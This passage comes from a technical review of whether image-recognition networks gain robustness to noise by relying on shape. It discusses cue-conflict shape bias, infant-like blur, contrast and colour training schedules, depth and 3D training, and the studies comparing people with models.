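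Kayyam and Burgert both think that ordinary networks respond to small local features, but they disagree about whether a local contour counts as shape.

### Shape sensitivity and robustness

If the cue-conflict score is a poor measure of shape use, the missing correlation with robustness among versions of ResNet-50 is weaker evidence against the shape hypothesis than it seemed. Kim and colleagues did not test robustness, but Gavrikov and Keuper measured accuracy on ImageNet-C for what appear to be six of the same networks. Combining the two sets of measurements gives this:

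| Training of ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest version | 74% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 28.8% |
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 41.1% |
| Stylised and ordinary, then ordinary | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 | about 44% |
| Stylised and ordinary | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Improved general recipe | 19% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 50.0% |
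| PRIME | 34% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 55.3% |

The networks rank in exactly the same order by shape sensitivity as by accuracy on corrupted pictures, while the cue-conflict score shows no such pattern. Two of them, Shape-ResNet (third row) and the network that used the improved general recipe, had seemed to become more robust without relying more on shape. Both are considerably more sensitive to shape than the ordinary network, so they no longer count against the strong form of the hypothesis. Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't explain the pattern, since the networks rank in nearly the same order by the share of their accuracy that they keep under corruption.

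Six networks is a small sample, and a common cause could still explain the whole pattern. White line drawings are unfamiliar pictures, so training that helps a network handle unfamiliar pictures may raise both its shape sensitivity and its robustness. But the rearranged texture patches are also unfamiliar, and only the improved recipe raised sensitivity to them, so a general tolerance of unfamiliar pictures doesn't obviously explain the results for the other networks.

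The edge-map experiment by Mummadi and colleagues is still the better test of cause and effect. The ratio's flaws don't undermine it much, because the number of shape answers itself quadrupled. But cue-conflict images mostly test the recognition of edges, which that network was trained to do. The result is therefore strong evidence that recognising contours is not enough for robustness, and much weaker evidence about global shape.

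Doshi and colleagues found that networks that did better on their rearranged pictures, which test the use of global shape, also tended to be more robust to noise. But they compared existing networks, which also differ in training method, so the cause remains unclear. An experiment that raised performance on those pictures without adding variety to the training images would test the original idea more directly than any experiment based on the cue-conflict score.

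## Training that imitates the development of infant vision

Newborns have blurred, almost colourless vision and miss faint contrasts, and their sight takes years to mature. Several groups have trained networks on pictures that gradually become clearer in the same way. These groups expect a network that starts with only coarse, high-contrast structure to learn to recognise objects by shape, and to keep doing so when the pictures become clear. The training pictures contain no added noise or borrowed textures, so any improvement on noisy pictures is robustness in the strict sense. But the training pictures vary in sharpness, contrast and colour, and this added variety could explain an improvement, as it could for stylised images.

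### Poor early vision as an advantage

Some babies are born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Even after surgeons remove the cataracts, these children can have lasting trouble with recognition, particularly of faces. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) think this is probably because the children missed part of the slow early development that other babies go through. The cataract evidence is only suggestive, because months without clear sight could also do the damage directly. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) also argues for a benefit from poor early input. It reports that networks trained on an infant-like progression of pictures relied more on global shape, and cites similar findings for colour vision and for hearing before birth.

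Most earlier training of this kind imitated only the blur, in a few fixed steps. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) write in *Getting into Shape*, a short conference paper, that this earlier training improved robustness and shape bias but left networks far below human level.

The benefit can also fade. In 2021, Jang and Tong trained some networks on faces and others on objects, gradually reducing the blur in the pictures. The face networks stayed robust to blur, but the object networks lost their robustness as the pictures became sharper. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), they mixed blurred and clear pictures instead, and the networks became more sensitive to shape and more robust to several kinds of noise. This result is stronger evidence for using blur as data augmentation than for ordering training to follow infant development.

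### Schedules for acuity, contrast and colour

Lu and colleagues collected published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each of three abilities: acuity (the finest detail a person can resolve), contrast sensitivity (the ability to detect faint differences in brightness) and chromatic sensitivity (the ability to tell colours apart). Each pass through the training set has a simulated age, and the curves determine how strongly a program degrades the pictures at that age. All tests use full-quality pictures, apart from any corruption being tested.

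For acuity, the program applies a Gaussian blur of this width:

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w ÷ (100 · x)

Here σ is the width of the blur in pixels (elsewhere it is the strength of the noise), w is the width of the picture, and x is the acuity in optician's notation. A person with an acuity of 20/600 has to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600 feet. Newborns have roughly this acuity. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur is then 4 · 224 ÷ 100, or about 9 pixels, and a pattern at only 5 cycles per image loses about half its contrast. For a young child with an acuity of 20/40, the blur is 0.6 pixels, and a pattern doesn't lose that much contrast until it reaches 70 cycles per image.

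The contrast schedule works differently. The program splits the picture into waves of different spatial frequencies, finds the power of each, and deletes every wave below a threshold T:

T = P · β · (1 − C) ÷ max(⌊t ÷ λ⌋, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, C is contrast sensitivity as a share of its adult level, and t is the simulated age in months. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ can make it fall faster at later ages. One version of the training uses β = 0.0001 and λ = 150. Suppose a one-month-old has 5% of adult contrast sensitivity. The threshold is then 0.0001 · 0.95 = 0.000095 of P. A 12-year-old has about 93% of adult sensitivity, which gives 0.0001 · 0.07 = 0.000007 of P. The denominator is 1 in both cases and stays at 1 until age 25 when λ = 150, so in this version only the growth of C lowers the threshold.

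Blur weakens every fine pattern, however strong. The contrast threshold removes faint patterns, including coarse ones such as the gentle shading of a wall, and keeps fine patterns that are strong enough, such as the stripes of a nearby zebra. Most of what it removes is still fine detail, because photographs have little power at high frequencies.

Colour is the simplest of the three. The program mixes each picture with its greyscale copy:

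picture at age t = (1 − S) · greyscale + S · full colour

S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. A pixel with an original red value of 0.8 and a grey value of 0.5 has a red value of 0.53 at S = 0.1 and 0.77 at S = 0.9.

### Shape bias near the human level

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 300 passes. They searched 48 combinations of settings on a small image collection and picked three versions, which they then used on larger collections without further tuning. The versions differ mainly in how fast the simulated child grows up. These are the results on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories:

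| Training | Simulated months per pass | Passes until age 25 | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | none | 34% |
| Version favouring accuracy | 4 | 75 | 70% |
| Balanced version | 2 | 150 | 83% |
| Version favouring shape | 1 | 300 | 90% |

The version favouring accuracy doubled the ordinary network's shape bias and was slightly more accurate on clean pictures (65.0% against 63.0%). The balanced version was 4.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Across the search, settings that gave a higher shape bias tended to give lower accuracy, and the version favouring shape is at the low-accuracy end of that trade-off. Its shape bias of 90% is between the 88% that Huber and colleagues measured in 4- to 6-year-olds and the adult 96%.

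The balanced version also raised the shape bias of eight other designs, including two vision transformers, and of networks trained without labels. In the balanced network, shape bias was already 87% at a simulated age of 20 months, after about ten passes, and it stayed high while the pictures became clearer.

Some details make the size of the effect less certain. Lu and colleagues report the median of the shape biases for the 16 categories, not one ratio over all images. In *Getting into Shape*, they report 45% for the ordinary network and between 71% and 91% for the trained versions, a smaller but still large gap. They also chose the three versions partly by their shape bias, then used the same cue-conflict test on the larger networks. Choosing the best of 48 settings on one set of images tends to exaggerate the result on those images. However, the figures barely changed between the small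 collection (73%, 82% and 94%) and ecoset, so the exaggeration is probably small.

### Noise, blur, weather and image quality

Lu and colleagues tested the networks on sixteen corruptions, each at five severities. These were four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), four kinds of blur, four weather effects (rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window) and four losses of image quality (pixelation, JPEG compression, missing pixels and wavy distortion). At high severities, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on losses of image quality. The balanced network was less accurate on clean pictures, so better recognition in general can't explain the improvement.

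The sixteen corruptions leave out fog and lowered contrast, which ImageNet-C includes. Yin and colleagues found that networks trained on white noise or on low frequencies got worse on these two. This training could plausibly do similar harm, because a network that has learned from strong waves might fail when fog weakens them all.

Lu and colleagues also tested random noise of a fixed total size, which they class as an adversarial attack even though it is not tailored to a particular network. In a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, their strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is within the range of ImageNet-C. The network trained on the infant schedules was about one and a half times as accurate as the ordinary one at that strength, and about three times as accurate under the strongest impulse noise.

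The training also helped against attacks tailored to the network. Accuracy rose from 17% to 40% under a one-step attack and from 11% to 39% under one that takes many small steps.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training at three strengths. The adversarially trained networks did well on the kinds of attack they had trained on and on JPEG compression. The balanced network matched or beat them on most other corruptions, was about twice as accurate under the strongest impulse noise, and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train.

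Adversarial training is a weak baseline for random noise, though, since Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse on ImageNet-C than an ordinary one. Comparing the infant schedules with noise training would show whether they are a good way to get robustness to noise or only better than training that doesn't address noise.

### What the human data cover

Lu and colleagues compared their networks with people on two measures, shape bias and accuracy under Gaussian blur. The human blur data came from Jang and Tong's 2021 study, in which 20 volunteers had to recognise objects and faces at increasing levels of blur. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply as blur increased, while the balanced network's accuracy declined roughly as people's did.

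Gaussian blur is the only corruption that the acuity schedule uses in training. Lu and colleagues gave all networks the same augmentations, including random blur, so the ordinary network had some training on blur, but the balanced network had far more. Its near-human accuracy on blurred pictures therefore partly reflects training on the same corruption, like the good results of noise-trained networks on noise.

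On the four kinds of noise, the experiments compared networks only with other networks. Doubling an ordinary network's accuracy can still leave a wide gap between networks and people. If the ordinary network gets 15% of heavily noisy pictures right, for example, a network twice as accurate gets 30%. Nobody has measured how people would do on the same pictures with 565 categories to choose from. The experiments therefore show a near-human shape bias and better noise robustness than ordinary training gives, but not near-human robustness to noise. The Tübingen pictures would allow a direct test without new volunteers, since the human answers already exist.

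### Shapes hidden in scenes

Because the cue-conflict score has flaws, another test of shape is useful. Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene together form one of 16 shapes. For instance, the houses of a medieval village might form the outline of a cat. People see such shapes effortlessly. Shape recall measures how often a network names the hidden shape, and scene recall measures how often it names the scene.

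| ResNet-50 training | Names the hidden shape | Names the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | about 60% |
| Stylised images | 14.3% | about 60% |
| Infant schedules, version favouring accuracy | 16.4% | 46.3% |
| Infant schedules, version favouring shape | 36.2% | 20.1% |

The version favouring shape found more than twice as many shapes as the network trained on stylised images. It also did better than a large vision transformer (17.1%) and three now-outdated multimodal models, the best of which, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 21.2%. Lu and colleagues point out that training on stylised images gives a network a high shape bias but little ability to find these shapes, so a network can do well on cue-conflict images without recognising shape in general.

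This is better evidence that the network uses global shape than a cue-conflict score is, because a hidden outline consists only of the arrangement of its parts. Shape recall also can't rise merely because the network gets worse at naming scenes, whereas a ratio can. But hidden shapes like these usually stand out when one squints, because they consist of broad light and dark areas. A network that relies on strong, coarse waves therefore has an advantage even if it is no better at combining parts into a whole. Blurring the test pictures for the ordinary network, as Wolff and colleagues did with cue-conflict images, would show how much of the difference comes from this advantage.

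A shape recall of 36% is also far from what people manage, even though the same training gives a shape bias of about 90%.

### Contrast matters more than blur

To find out which schedule contributes most to the shape bias, Lu and colleagues trained networks on each of the seven possible combinations of the acuity, colour and contrast schedules. All three together gave a shape bias of 85% in this experiment. Contrast alone gave 73%, acuity alone 41%, and acuity with colour 44%, compared with 34% for ordinary training.

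Robustness followed a similar pattern. Contrast alone improved accuracy on most corruptions, including noise. Acuity alone and colour alone helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression but did little against noise or bad weather. All three together gave the largest and broadest improvement. Each condition has only one trained network, which is enough to trust the gap between 73% and 41% but not the one between 41% and 44%.

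This was unexpected because earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that strong low-frequency waves in a picture carry the layout of an object, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. Blur keeps both, but the contrast threshold keeps only the strong ones. The exact form of the threshold seems not to matter much, since versions that fade the weak waves out gradually, or that follow the measured sensitivity of infants at each frequency, gave similar results.

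However, the comparison isn't quite even, because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so a network on the contrast schedule spends more of its training with strongly degraded pictures. Every network also trained with random blur and random greyscale, which left the acuity and colour schedules with less to add. A fairer test would give all three schedules the same duration and remove the overlapping augmentations. Lu and colleagues trained a balanced network without random blur, and its shape bias hardly changed, but that network still had all three schedules.

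### Does the order matter?

If the schedules work only as augmentation, the same degraded pictures should help as much in any order. Lu and colleagues trained a balanced network with the simulated ages shuffled at random, so that a pass with newborn vision might follow one with the vision of a 15-year-old. After about the first 20 months, the network trained in chronological order had a consistently higher shape bias, with more shape answers as well as fewer texture answers. These results are averages over three networks of each type.

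Order therefore adds something to shape bias. The difference is hard to explain by variety alone, because both networks had the same variety. The shuffled network also scored lower even though it still had some degraded pictures late in its training. But this control measured only shape bias. Robustness to noise might depend on order too, or it might come entirely from exposure to degraded pictures. Testing the shuffled networks on the sixteen corruptions would settle that.

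Human development suggests another test of timing. Huber and colleagues conclude that children's robustness is essentially in place by the age of five, but contrast sensitivity roughly doubles between the ages of 4 and 18. If the training is a good model of human development, the later part of the contrast schedule should be unnecessary for robustness. In the balanced version, age five comes after 30 of the 300 passes. A network trained on fully clear pictures from then on should be nearly as robust as one that follows the schedule to age 25. If it loses its robustness, as Jang and Tong's object networks did, the schedule may be useful for training without being a good explanation of why people are robust.

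### Videos instead of labelled photographs

Babies also learn without anyone labelling what they see, and they see objects move. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains networks under both conditions. It uses self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures to give similar responses to different views of the same thing. A simple classifier on top of the trained network then shows how well the network's responses separate the categories.

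The training pictures came mainly from videos that circle around single objects, about 4,500 objects in ten categories. Cai and colleagues combined three elements, which they call CATDiet:

- Colour increases in five stages. In the earliest stage, full colour has a weight of between 0.20 and 0.36 in the mixture with greyscale.
- Blur decreases in five stages, from a width of 4 pixels to none.
- The network learns to give similar responses to neighbouring frames of a video, which show the same object from slightly different angles.

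This phase lasts 30 passes. A longer version, CombDiet, adds 70 passes with ordinary augmentations, but the network still learns to match neighbouring frames.

Each element alone improved accuracy on corrupted pictures, including those with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, and combining the elements improved it more. CombDiet also beat standard self-supervised training on clean pictures, on types of picture outside the training set, and on judging which of two objects is closer. The improvement held for networks trained on video from a camera worn on a child's head.

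This result is compatible with the finding by Lu and colleagues that acuity and colour do little by themselves, even though Cai and colleagues used no contrast schedule. Their blur lasts much longer relative to the rest of the training. By the formula of Lu and colleagues, a blur of 4 pixels corresponds to an acuity of about 20/270 and a blur of 1 pixel to about 20/67, and the pictures stay blurred by at least 1 pixel for 25 of the 30 passes. An average over fifteen corruptions can also rise because of better results on blur and compression, where Lu and colleagues found that acuity helped too. The study by Cai and colleagues therefore gives less reason to think that early blur protects against noise in particular.

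The networks changed during training in ways that resemble the rise and fall of synapse numbers in the macaque visual cortex. Their judgements of depth also resembled those of infants at a "visual cliff", a glass floor over an apparent drop. Neither of the paper's comparisons with biology tests whether the networks recognise noisy objects as well as people do.

The frame-matching element suggests a different source of shape perception. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on what a moving animal or robot would see, and the networks changed from relying on colour to relying on shape. By varying the input one factor at a time, they found that the change came from seeing many views of the same object. If that is right, a child may learn a chair's shape by walking around it, without blurred vision, and poor early sight is only one possible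 route to a shape bias.

### Shape, or practice without faint detail?

The contrast schedule might make a network tolerate noise directly, with the higher shape bias as a by-product. A short calculation shows why. White noise of strength σ adds an average power of N · σ² to every wave in a picture, where N is the number of pixels. The strongest wave in most photographs is the overall brightness (a wave of zero frequency), whose power is (N · m)² for an average brightness of m. So, relative to the strongest wave, the power of the noise is:

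noise power ÷ P = σ² ÷ (N · m²)

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with an average brightness of 0.45, N · m² is about 10,160. The threshold for a one-month-old, 0.000095 of P, equals the power of white noise with σ = √(0.000095 · 10,160), or about 0.98. The threshold for a 12-year-old corresponds to σ = 0.27. The strongest noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38.

Early in training, the schedule thus deletes every part of a picture that extremely heavy white noise would hide. At the simulated age of 12, which the balanced network reaches after 72 passes, the schedule still deletes what fairly heavy noise would hide. A network can't learn to depend on detail missing from its training pictures, whether the detail belongs to a texture or an outline. Much fine texture is faint, so the network would also give fewer texture answers on cue-conflict images.

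This explanation also has gaps. Deleting a wave doesn't train the network to ignore the random values that noise would put in its place, so its filters might still respond to them. Blur also removes the fine detail that white noise obscures, yet the acuity schedule did little against noise, though it ran for less of the training. The gains on icy windows and wavy distortion are harder to explain this way because these corruptions also disturb strong, coarse structure.

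*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that degrading pictures is a fairly weak way to discourage reliance on texture. Small networks had to name one of four shapes, each filled with one of four textures, and the texture usually matched the shape in training. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network was right on only 5.6% of pictures in which the texture pointed to a different shape, compared with 81.2% when the textures were random in the first part of training. Degraded pictures in which texture still predicted the answer helped less. Shape bias seems to depend on how well texture predicts the label early on, and degrading a photograph reduces this only to the extent that it hides the texture. The experiment didn't test noise.

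Testing the already trained networks on correlated noise could help separate the two explanations, because correlated noise does not hide fine detail first, as white noise does. If the infant schedules work by keeping the network from depending on faint detail, they should help much less under correlated noise than under white noise. If they work because the network recognises whole shapes, much of the benefit should remain as long as the outlines are visible.

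A stronger control would apply the contrast schedule to a task in which outlines are useless, such as telling wool from gravel or bark in close-up photographs. The pictures would be degraded in the same sequence, but the network would have no reason to learn shapes. If the schedule improved tolerance of white noise over ordinary training by about as much as it does in Lu and colleagues' object networks, shape could not be the reason for the network's robustness. If it brought no improvement, that would be the best support so far for the strong form of the shape hypothesis.

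## Training on three-dimensional structure and other physical properties

Training on edge maps and stylised images teaches a network to rely more on outlines in flat pictures. People, however, learn the three-dimensional form of objects by looking with two eyes, walking around them and picking them up. Knowing the depth, size and material of objects might give people a robustness that a network could not gain from any amount of training on outlines.

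Few controlled experiments have tested this idea with noise. Most studies that train networks on physical properties test them on new viewpoints or materials instead. The most direct evidence on pixel noise comes from two studies that added depth information to the training, and their results conflict.

### Rebuilding a scene from one photograph

Aygün, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 2D Representation Learning with a 3D Prior*, started from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers already trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. They trained these networks further on ImageNet photographs, with the added task of rebuilding each scene in three dimensions:

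1. The network turns a photograph into a set of features.
2. A second network, the decoder, converts the features into three flat grids at right angles to each other (a triplane). Every point in the scene has a position on each grid. A small network reads the values at those three positions and returns the point's colour and density.
3. A renderer follows a line of sight from a fixed camera through each pixel and combines the colours and densities along it. This produces a picture and a depth map, which gives the distance to the visible surface at every pixel.
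4. Training adjusts the networks so that the rendered picture matches the photograph and the rendered depth matches an estimate from ZoeDepth, an existing depth-estimation network.

This task could make the network lose the features it needs for telling categories apart. Aygün and colleagues therefore kept an unchanged copy of the original network and penalised any drift away from its features:

loss = 0.1 · picture error + depth error + feature drift + 0.001 · total density

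An error in depth thus costs ten times as much as an equal error in the picture. After ten passes through ImageNet, they discarded the decoder, froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features. These are the results for ViT-B, the middle of three network sizes:

| Test pictures | Original DINOv2 | After 3D training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet photographs | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Artistic renditions | 63.3% | 65.9% |
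| Sketches | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| Computer-generated objects, varied textures | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| Computer-generated objects, varied sizes | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Fog | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Camera (ISO) noise | 63.9% | 63.3% |

Shape bias on the cue-conflict images also rose, with larger gains in the larger networks. ISO noise, which imitates the grain of a camera set to high light sensitivity, was the only pixel noise among the nine corruptions tested. Accuracy on the other eight changed by between −0.1 and +0.5 points. Accuracy on clean photographs rose by 0.6 points, so the gap between clean and corrupted pictures widened slightly for every corruption. The gap between clean photographs and renditions or sketches narrowed.

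The network's training task may explain this pattern. A cartoon of a goldfish changes its colours and surface but mostly keeps the arrangement of its parts. Depth also depends on arrangement rather than colour, so features that encode depth should survive the change. Noise doesn't alter the object's surface or arrangement, but it disturbs the pixel values from which the network has to infer both. Because the training photographs were clean, the network could learn to estimate depth from sharp edges and fine gradients of texture, which white noise hides first. The 0.6-point fall is too small to show that 3D training does harm, especially without a measure of how much results vary between training runs, but there is no sign of a benefit.

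Aygün and colleagues also replaced the triplane and renderer with an ordinary decoder that predicted the picture and depth map directly. The improvement disappeared, with accuracy at 63.1% on renditions, 50.7% on sketches and 84.3% on clean photographs. The improvement therefore required the explicit 3D representation as well as further training on the same photographs and depth estimates. The penalty on drift mattered even more, since accuracy on renditions fell to 34.2% without it.

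The experiment avoids the main weakness of stylised training, which is the variety it adds to the images, because it used only ordinary crops and mirror images of photographs. Shape bias rose, but robustness to noise did not. This is weak evidence against the strong form of the shape hypothesis, because the gains on renditions and sketches were only two or three points, and a shift that small might have no measurable effect on robustness to noise.

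### Depth from driving videos

Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, found a benefit under pixel noise. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They attached two decoders to one ResNet18, one for these labels and one for depth.

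The depth task needed no depth labels. The network estimates the depth in one video frame, and another network estimates how the camera moved between that frame and its neighbours. A program uses both estimates to work out how the neighbouring frames would look from the first frame's camera position, and training reduces the mismatch between the result and the real frame. The mismatch is small only if the depth estimates are roughly right.

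Klingner and colleagues trained networks on clean pictures and added Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise only during testing. They measured what share of its score on clean pictures each network kept. Very weak noise had little effect. At standard deviations of about 2 and above, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the network trained on depth kept clearly more of its score than one trained on labels alone. This held for both kinds of noise and on two collections of street scenes.

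The depth-trained network was still fragile. It kept only 28% of its clean-image score under noise with a standard deviation of 16, or about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is milder than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. This is hardly human-level robustness, although the figure can't be compared directly with classification results because labelling every pixel is harder than naming one object.

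Depth may also not be the cause. The labelled pictures numbered 2,975, while the depth task brought in 28,937 video frames from a different collection. Klingner and colleagues varied how much each task contributed to the shared part of the network:

update = λ · labelling signal + (1 − λ) · depth signal

At λ = 1, the depth task no longer changes the shared weights, yet the network still labelled clean images better than the one trained without videos. Klingner and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation layers, whose statistics still reflected the video frames, and conclude that the benefit comes at least partly from more varied data. On the labelled dataset, the gain in robustness to attacks also hardly depended on λ, and they saw the same with noise.

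The extra images, rather than the depth task, may account for the robustness, much as the painted textures may in stylised training. A noise test at λ = 1 would show how much of the robustness depends on the depth task. Aygün and colleagues added a 3D task but no new images, so their conflicting result is what one would expect if the extra images produced most of the robustness. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies also differ in task, network and type of noise.

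### A three-dimensional model for each category

A network can also contain an explicit 3D model of every category it has to recognise. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents each category as a box-shaped arrangement of small blobs, each with its own list of features. The training pictures are labelled with the object's orientation, so a program can work out where each blob appears in the picture. Training makes the network's features at that position resemble the blob's features and differ from those of distant blobs on the same object, blobs of other categories, and the background.

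To classify a picture, the network compares the features at every position with the stored ones:

score of a category = sum over positions of max(best match with any of its blobs, best match with background)

Suppose the features at one position match a bus blob at 0.8, a car blob at 0.6 and the background at 0.5. The position adds 0.8 to the score for "bus" and 0.6 to the score for "car". If a tree covers that part of the bus, the best match may be with the background, at 0.7. The position then adds 0.7 to both scores and doesn't affect which is higher.

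Jesslen and colleagues report that the network was much more robust than standard convolutional networks and transformers to covered objects, unusual settings and synthetic corruptions. The scoring rule helps explain the result for covered objects, since it leaves out the hidden parts and scores the object by the visible ones. It offers less protection against white noise, which disturbs every position. The rule also doesn't use the blobs' relative positions. The network uses three-dimensional knowledge only during training, to label parts, and labels for parts in flat pictures might work as well.

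### New light, materials and viewpoints

Computer graphics can vary one physical property at a time. Cutler and colleagues tested networks on renderings of 3D models with swapped textures, but renderings can also be used for training. For *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* (2022), Madan, Li and colleagues rebuilt 1,288 real indoor scenes on a computer and rendered them under different lighting, with different materials and from different camera heights. For materials, they divided 250 woods, fabrics, metals and other surfaces into five sets of 50. They reserved one set for testing and used between one and four of the others for training, keeping the total number of training pictures the same.

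They did the same for lighting and viewpoint. These are the accuracies of a ResNet18 on the sets it had not trained on:

| Property that changes | Trained on one set | Trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% |
| Material | 64% | 89% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% |

Variety therefore helped even though the number of pictures did not grow. Networks did best on new materials after training on varied materials, and the same was true of lighting and viewpoint. When the training pictures varied in a different property from the one tested, networks usually scored at least ten points lower.

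Madan and colleagues also tried style transfer as a substitute for real materials, using AdaIN, the method behind Stylized-ImageNet. Networks trained on four sets of images restyled with AdaIN did worse on new materials than networks trained on four sets of rendered materials.

An object's surroundings also helped. A network that received both the object and the whole scene recognised 94% of objects in new materials. Accuracy fell to 83% when Madan and colleagues heavily blurred the scene in training and testing but left the object sharp. People may likewise use the surrounding kitchen to recognise a kettle in a noisy image, in which case their robustness would not come only from the kettle's shape.

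None of these tests used pixel noise. Madan and colleagues object that the synthetic noise in benchmarks such as ImageNet-C doesn't reflect real-world changes, although photographs taken in dim light do contain noise. Their results give little reason to expect that training on varied physical properties would help with pixel noise, since training on variety in one property carried over poorly even to another.

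Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, did test corrupted pictures. They rendered 1,544 objects from 32 categories and made four training sets of about 185,000 pictures each, which differed only in the range of viewpoints. One ResNet18 trained on a single viewpoint and another on all viewpoints:

| Test pictures | Trained on one viewpoint | Trained on all viewpoints |
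|---|---|---|
| Clean, viewpoints from training | 99.3% | 93.0% |
| Clean, other viewpoints | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| Mildly corrupted, viewpoints from training | 62.7% | 37.1% |
| Mildly corrupted, other viewpoints | 7.6% | 34.4% |

Luo and Müller's table doesn't support their conclusion that varied viewpoints greatly improve robustness to corruption. The one-viewpoint network failed on other viewpoints even without corruption, so its 7.6% mostly reflects the change in viewpoint. The all-viewpoint network had trained on those viewpoints. When each network was tested on viewpoints from its own training, the one-viewpoint network kept 63% of its clean accuracy under corruption and the all-viewpoint network kept 40%. Part of that difference may arise because recognising an object from any side is harder and leaves less margin for error. But the experiment gives no evidence that seeing objects from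 many sides in itself protects against corruption.

Learning to match neighbouring views did make Cai and colleagues' video-trained networks more robust to corruption. Luo and Müller's networks learned only to label each picture correctly, which may be why the results differ.

### Shape without pixels

Some systems receive an object's three-dimensional form directly. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested their own system, Monty, which recognises objects by moving a sensor over them, as a person might explore a mug with one finger. At each step, Monty receives the location, orientation, curvature and colour of one small patch of surface. It compares these with stored models of 77 household objects and keeps a running score for each possible object, rotation and position. A mismatch in surface orientation can lower a score but a mismatch in colour can't,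 so Monty relies on shape by design.

Monty identified 98.6% of objects without noise and 95.1% with it. When the objects were also shown in new rotations, accuracy with noise was 88.1%, and it was still 73.1% when every surface was also the same blue.

The noise was in the measurements that Monty receives, not in pixels. Leadholm and colleagues shifted each sensed location by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, tilted the surface orientations by about 2 degrees, and disturbed hue and curvature. Location errors of this kind don't build up as the sensor moves. Monty adds up the differences between successive locations, and everything cancels except the first and the last:

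estimated movement = last sensed location − first sensed location

The error in each direction therefore has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 millimetres, regardless of the number of steps. That is small compared with a mug, and Monty can combine evidence from up to 500 steps.

The result shows that a system built around shape can tolerate small errors in its measurements of shape. A network given a noisy photograph must first find the surfaces in the pixels, and noise disrupts that step. The test skips it, because Monty gets its measurements from a simulated camera that records depth as well as colour. Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers only without noise, because they saw no equivalent way to add noise to both.

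Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025), in *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, compared people and networks on point clouds, which show an object's shape only through dots scattered over its surface. Fifty-five volunteers watched each cloud rotate for three seconds and chose among ten categories, such as chair, lamp and piano. When the clouds were reduced to 20% of their original 1,024 points, people were right 86.4% of the time. Point Transformer, an attention-based network, scored 87.1%, and DGCNN, a convolutional network, scored 48.6%.

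Neither network could have relied on texture, because point clouds have none. Both had trained on the same objects, with the same random removal of points. After training only on shape, one network was as robust as people and the other was far less robust, so the difference must come from their design.

Fu and colleagues traced the difference to a step in Point Transformer that repeatedly thins out the points, so that later layers describe larger parts of the object. Removing this step made the network fragile when points were sparse, while removing attention harmed it only mildly. Adding the step to DGCNN raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 82.9% when it was given 20% of the points.

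They interpret this as a shift from local to global shape. But thinning also gives the later layers practice with sparse point clouds, which could be a simpler explanation. A second experiment used objects rebuilt from blocks, and its results fit their interpretation less well. Blocks destroy local curvature but keep the overall form, so a network that relies on local detail should do badly. But with the largest blocks, the original DGCNN scored 74.3%, higher than people's 66.8%.

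Missing points also differ from noise, because they remove information without adding anything false. The closest equivalent of pixel noise would be to move every point by a random amount. Running that test on DGCNN with and without the thinning step would show whether combining information over larger regions also protects against noise. Texture could not explain the result, because the input has none.

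## Larger models, their shape bias and the gap today

While researchers tried to teach networks about shape and depth, training on far more pictures was closing the gap between people and models. Around 2020, laboratories began training models on hundreds of millions of pictures, mostly to raise accuracy and without trying to make them rely on shape. The best of these models recognise many kinds of distorted picture at least as well as people do. If the shape hypothesis is right, they should also have come to rely on shape.

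### The first models to match people

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Golpayegani and colleagues later used. The sets range from white noise and blur to sketches. Several volunteers saw each picture, so Geirhos and colleagues could also calculate error consistency, which is how much two observers' errors agree beyond chance.

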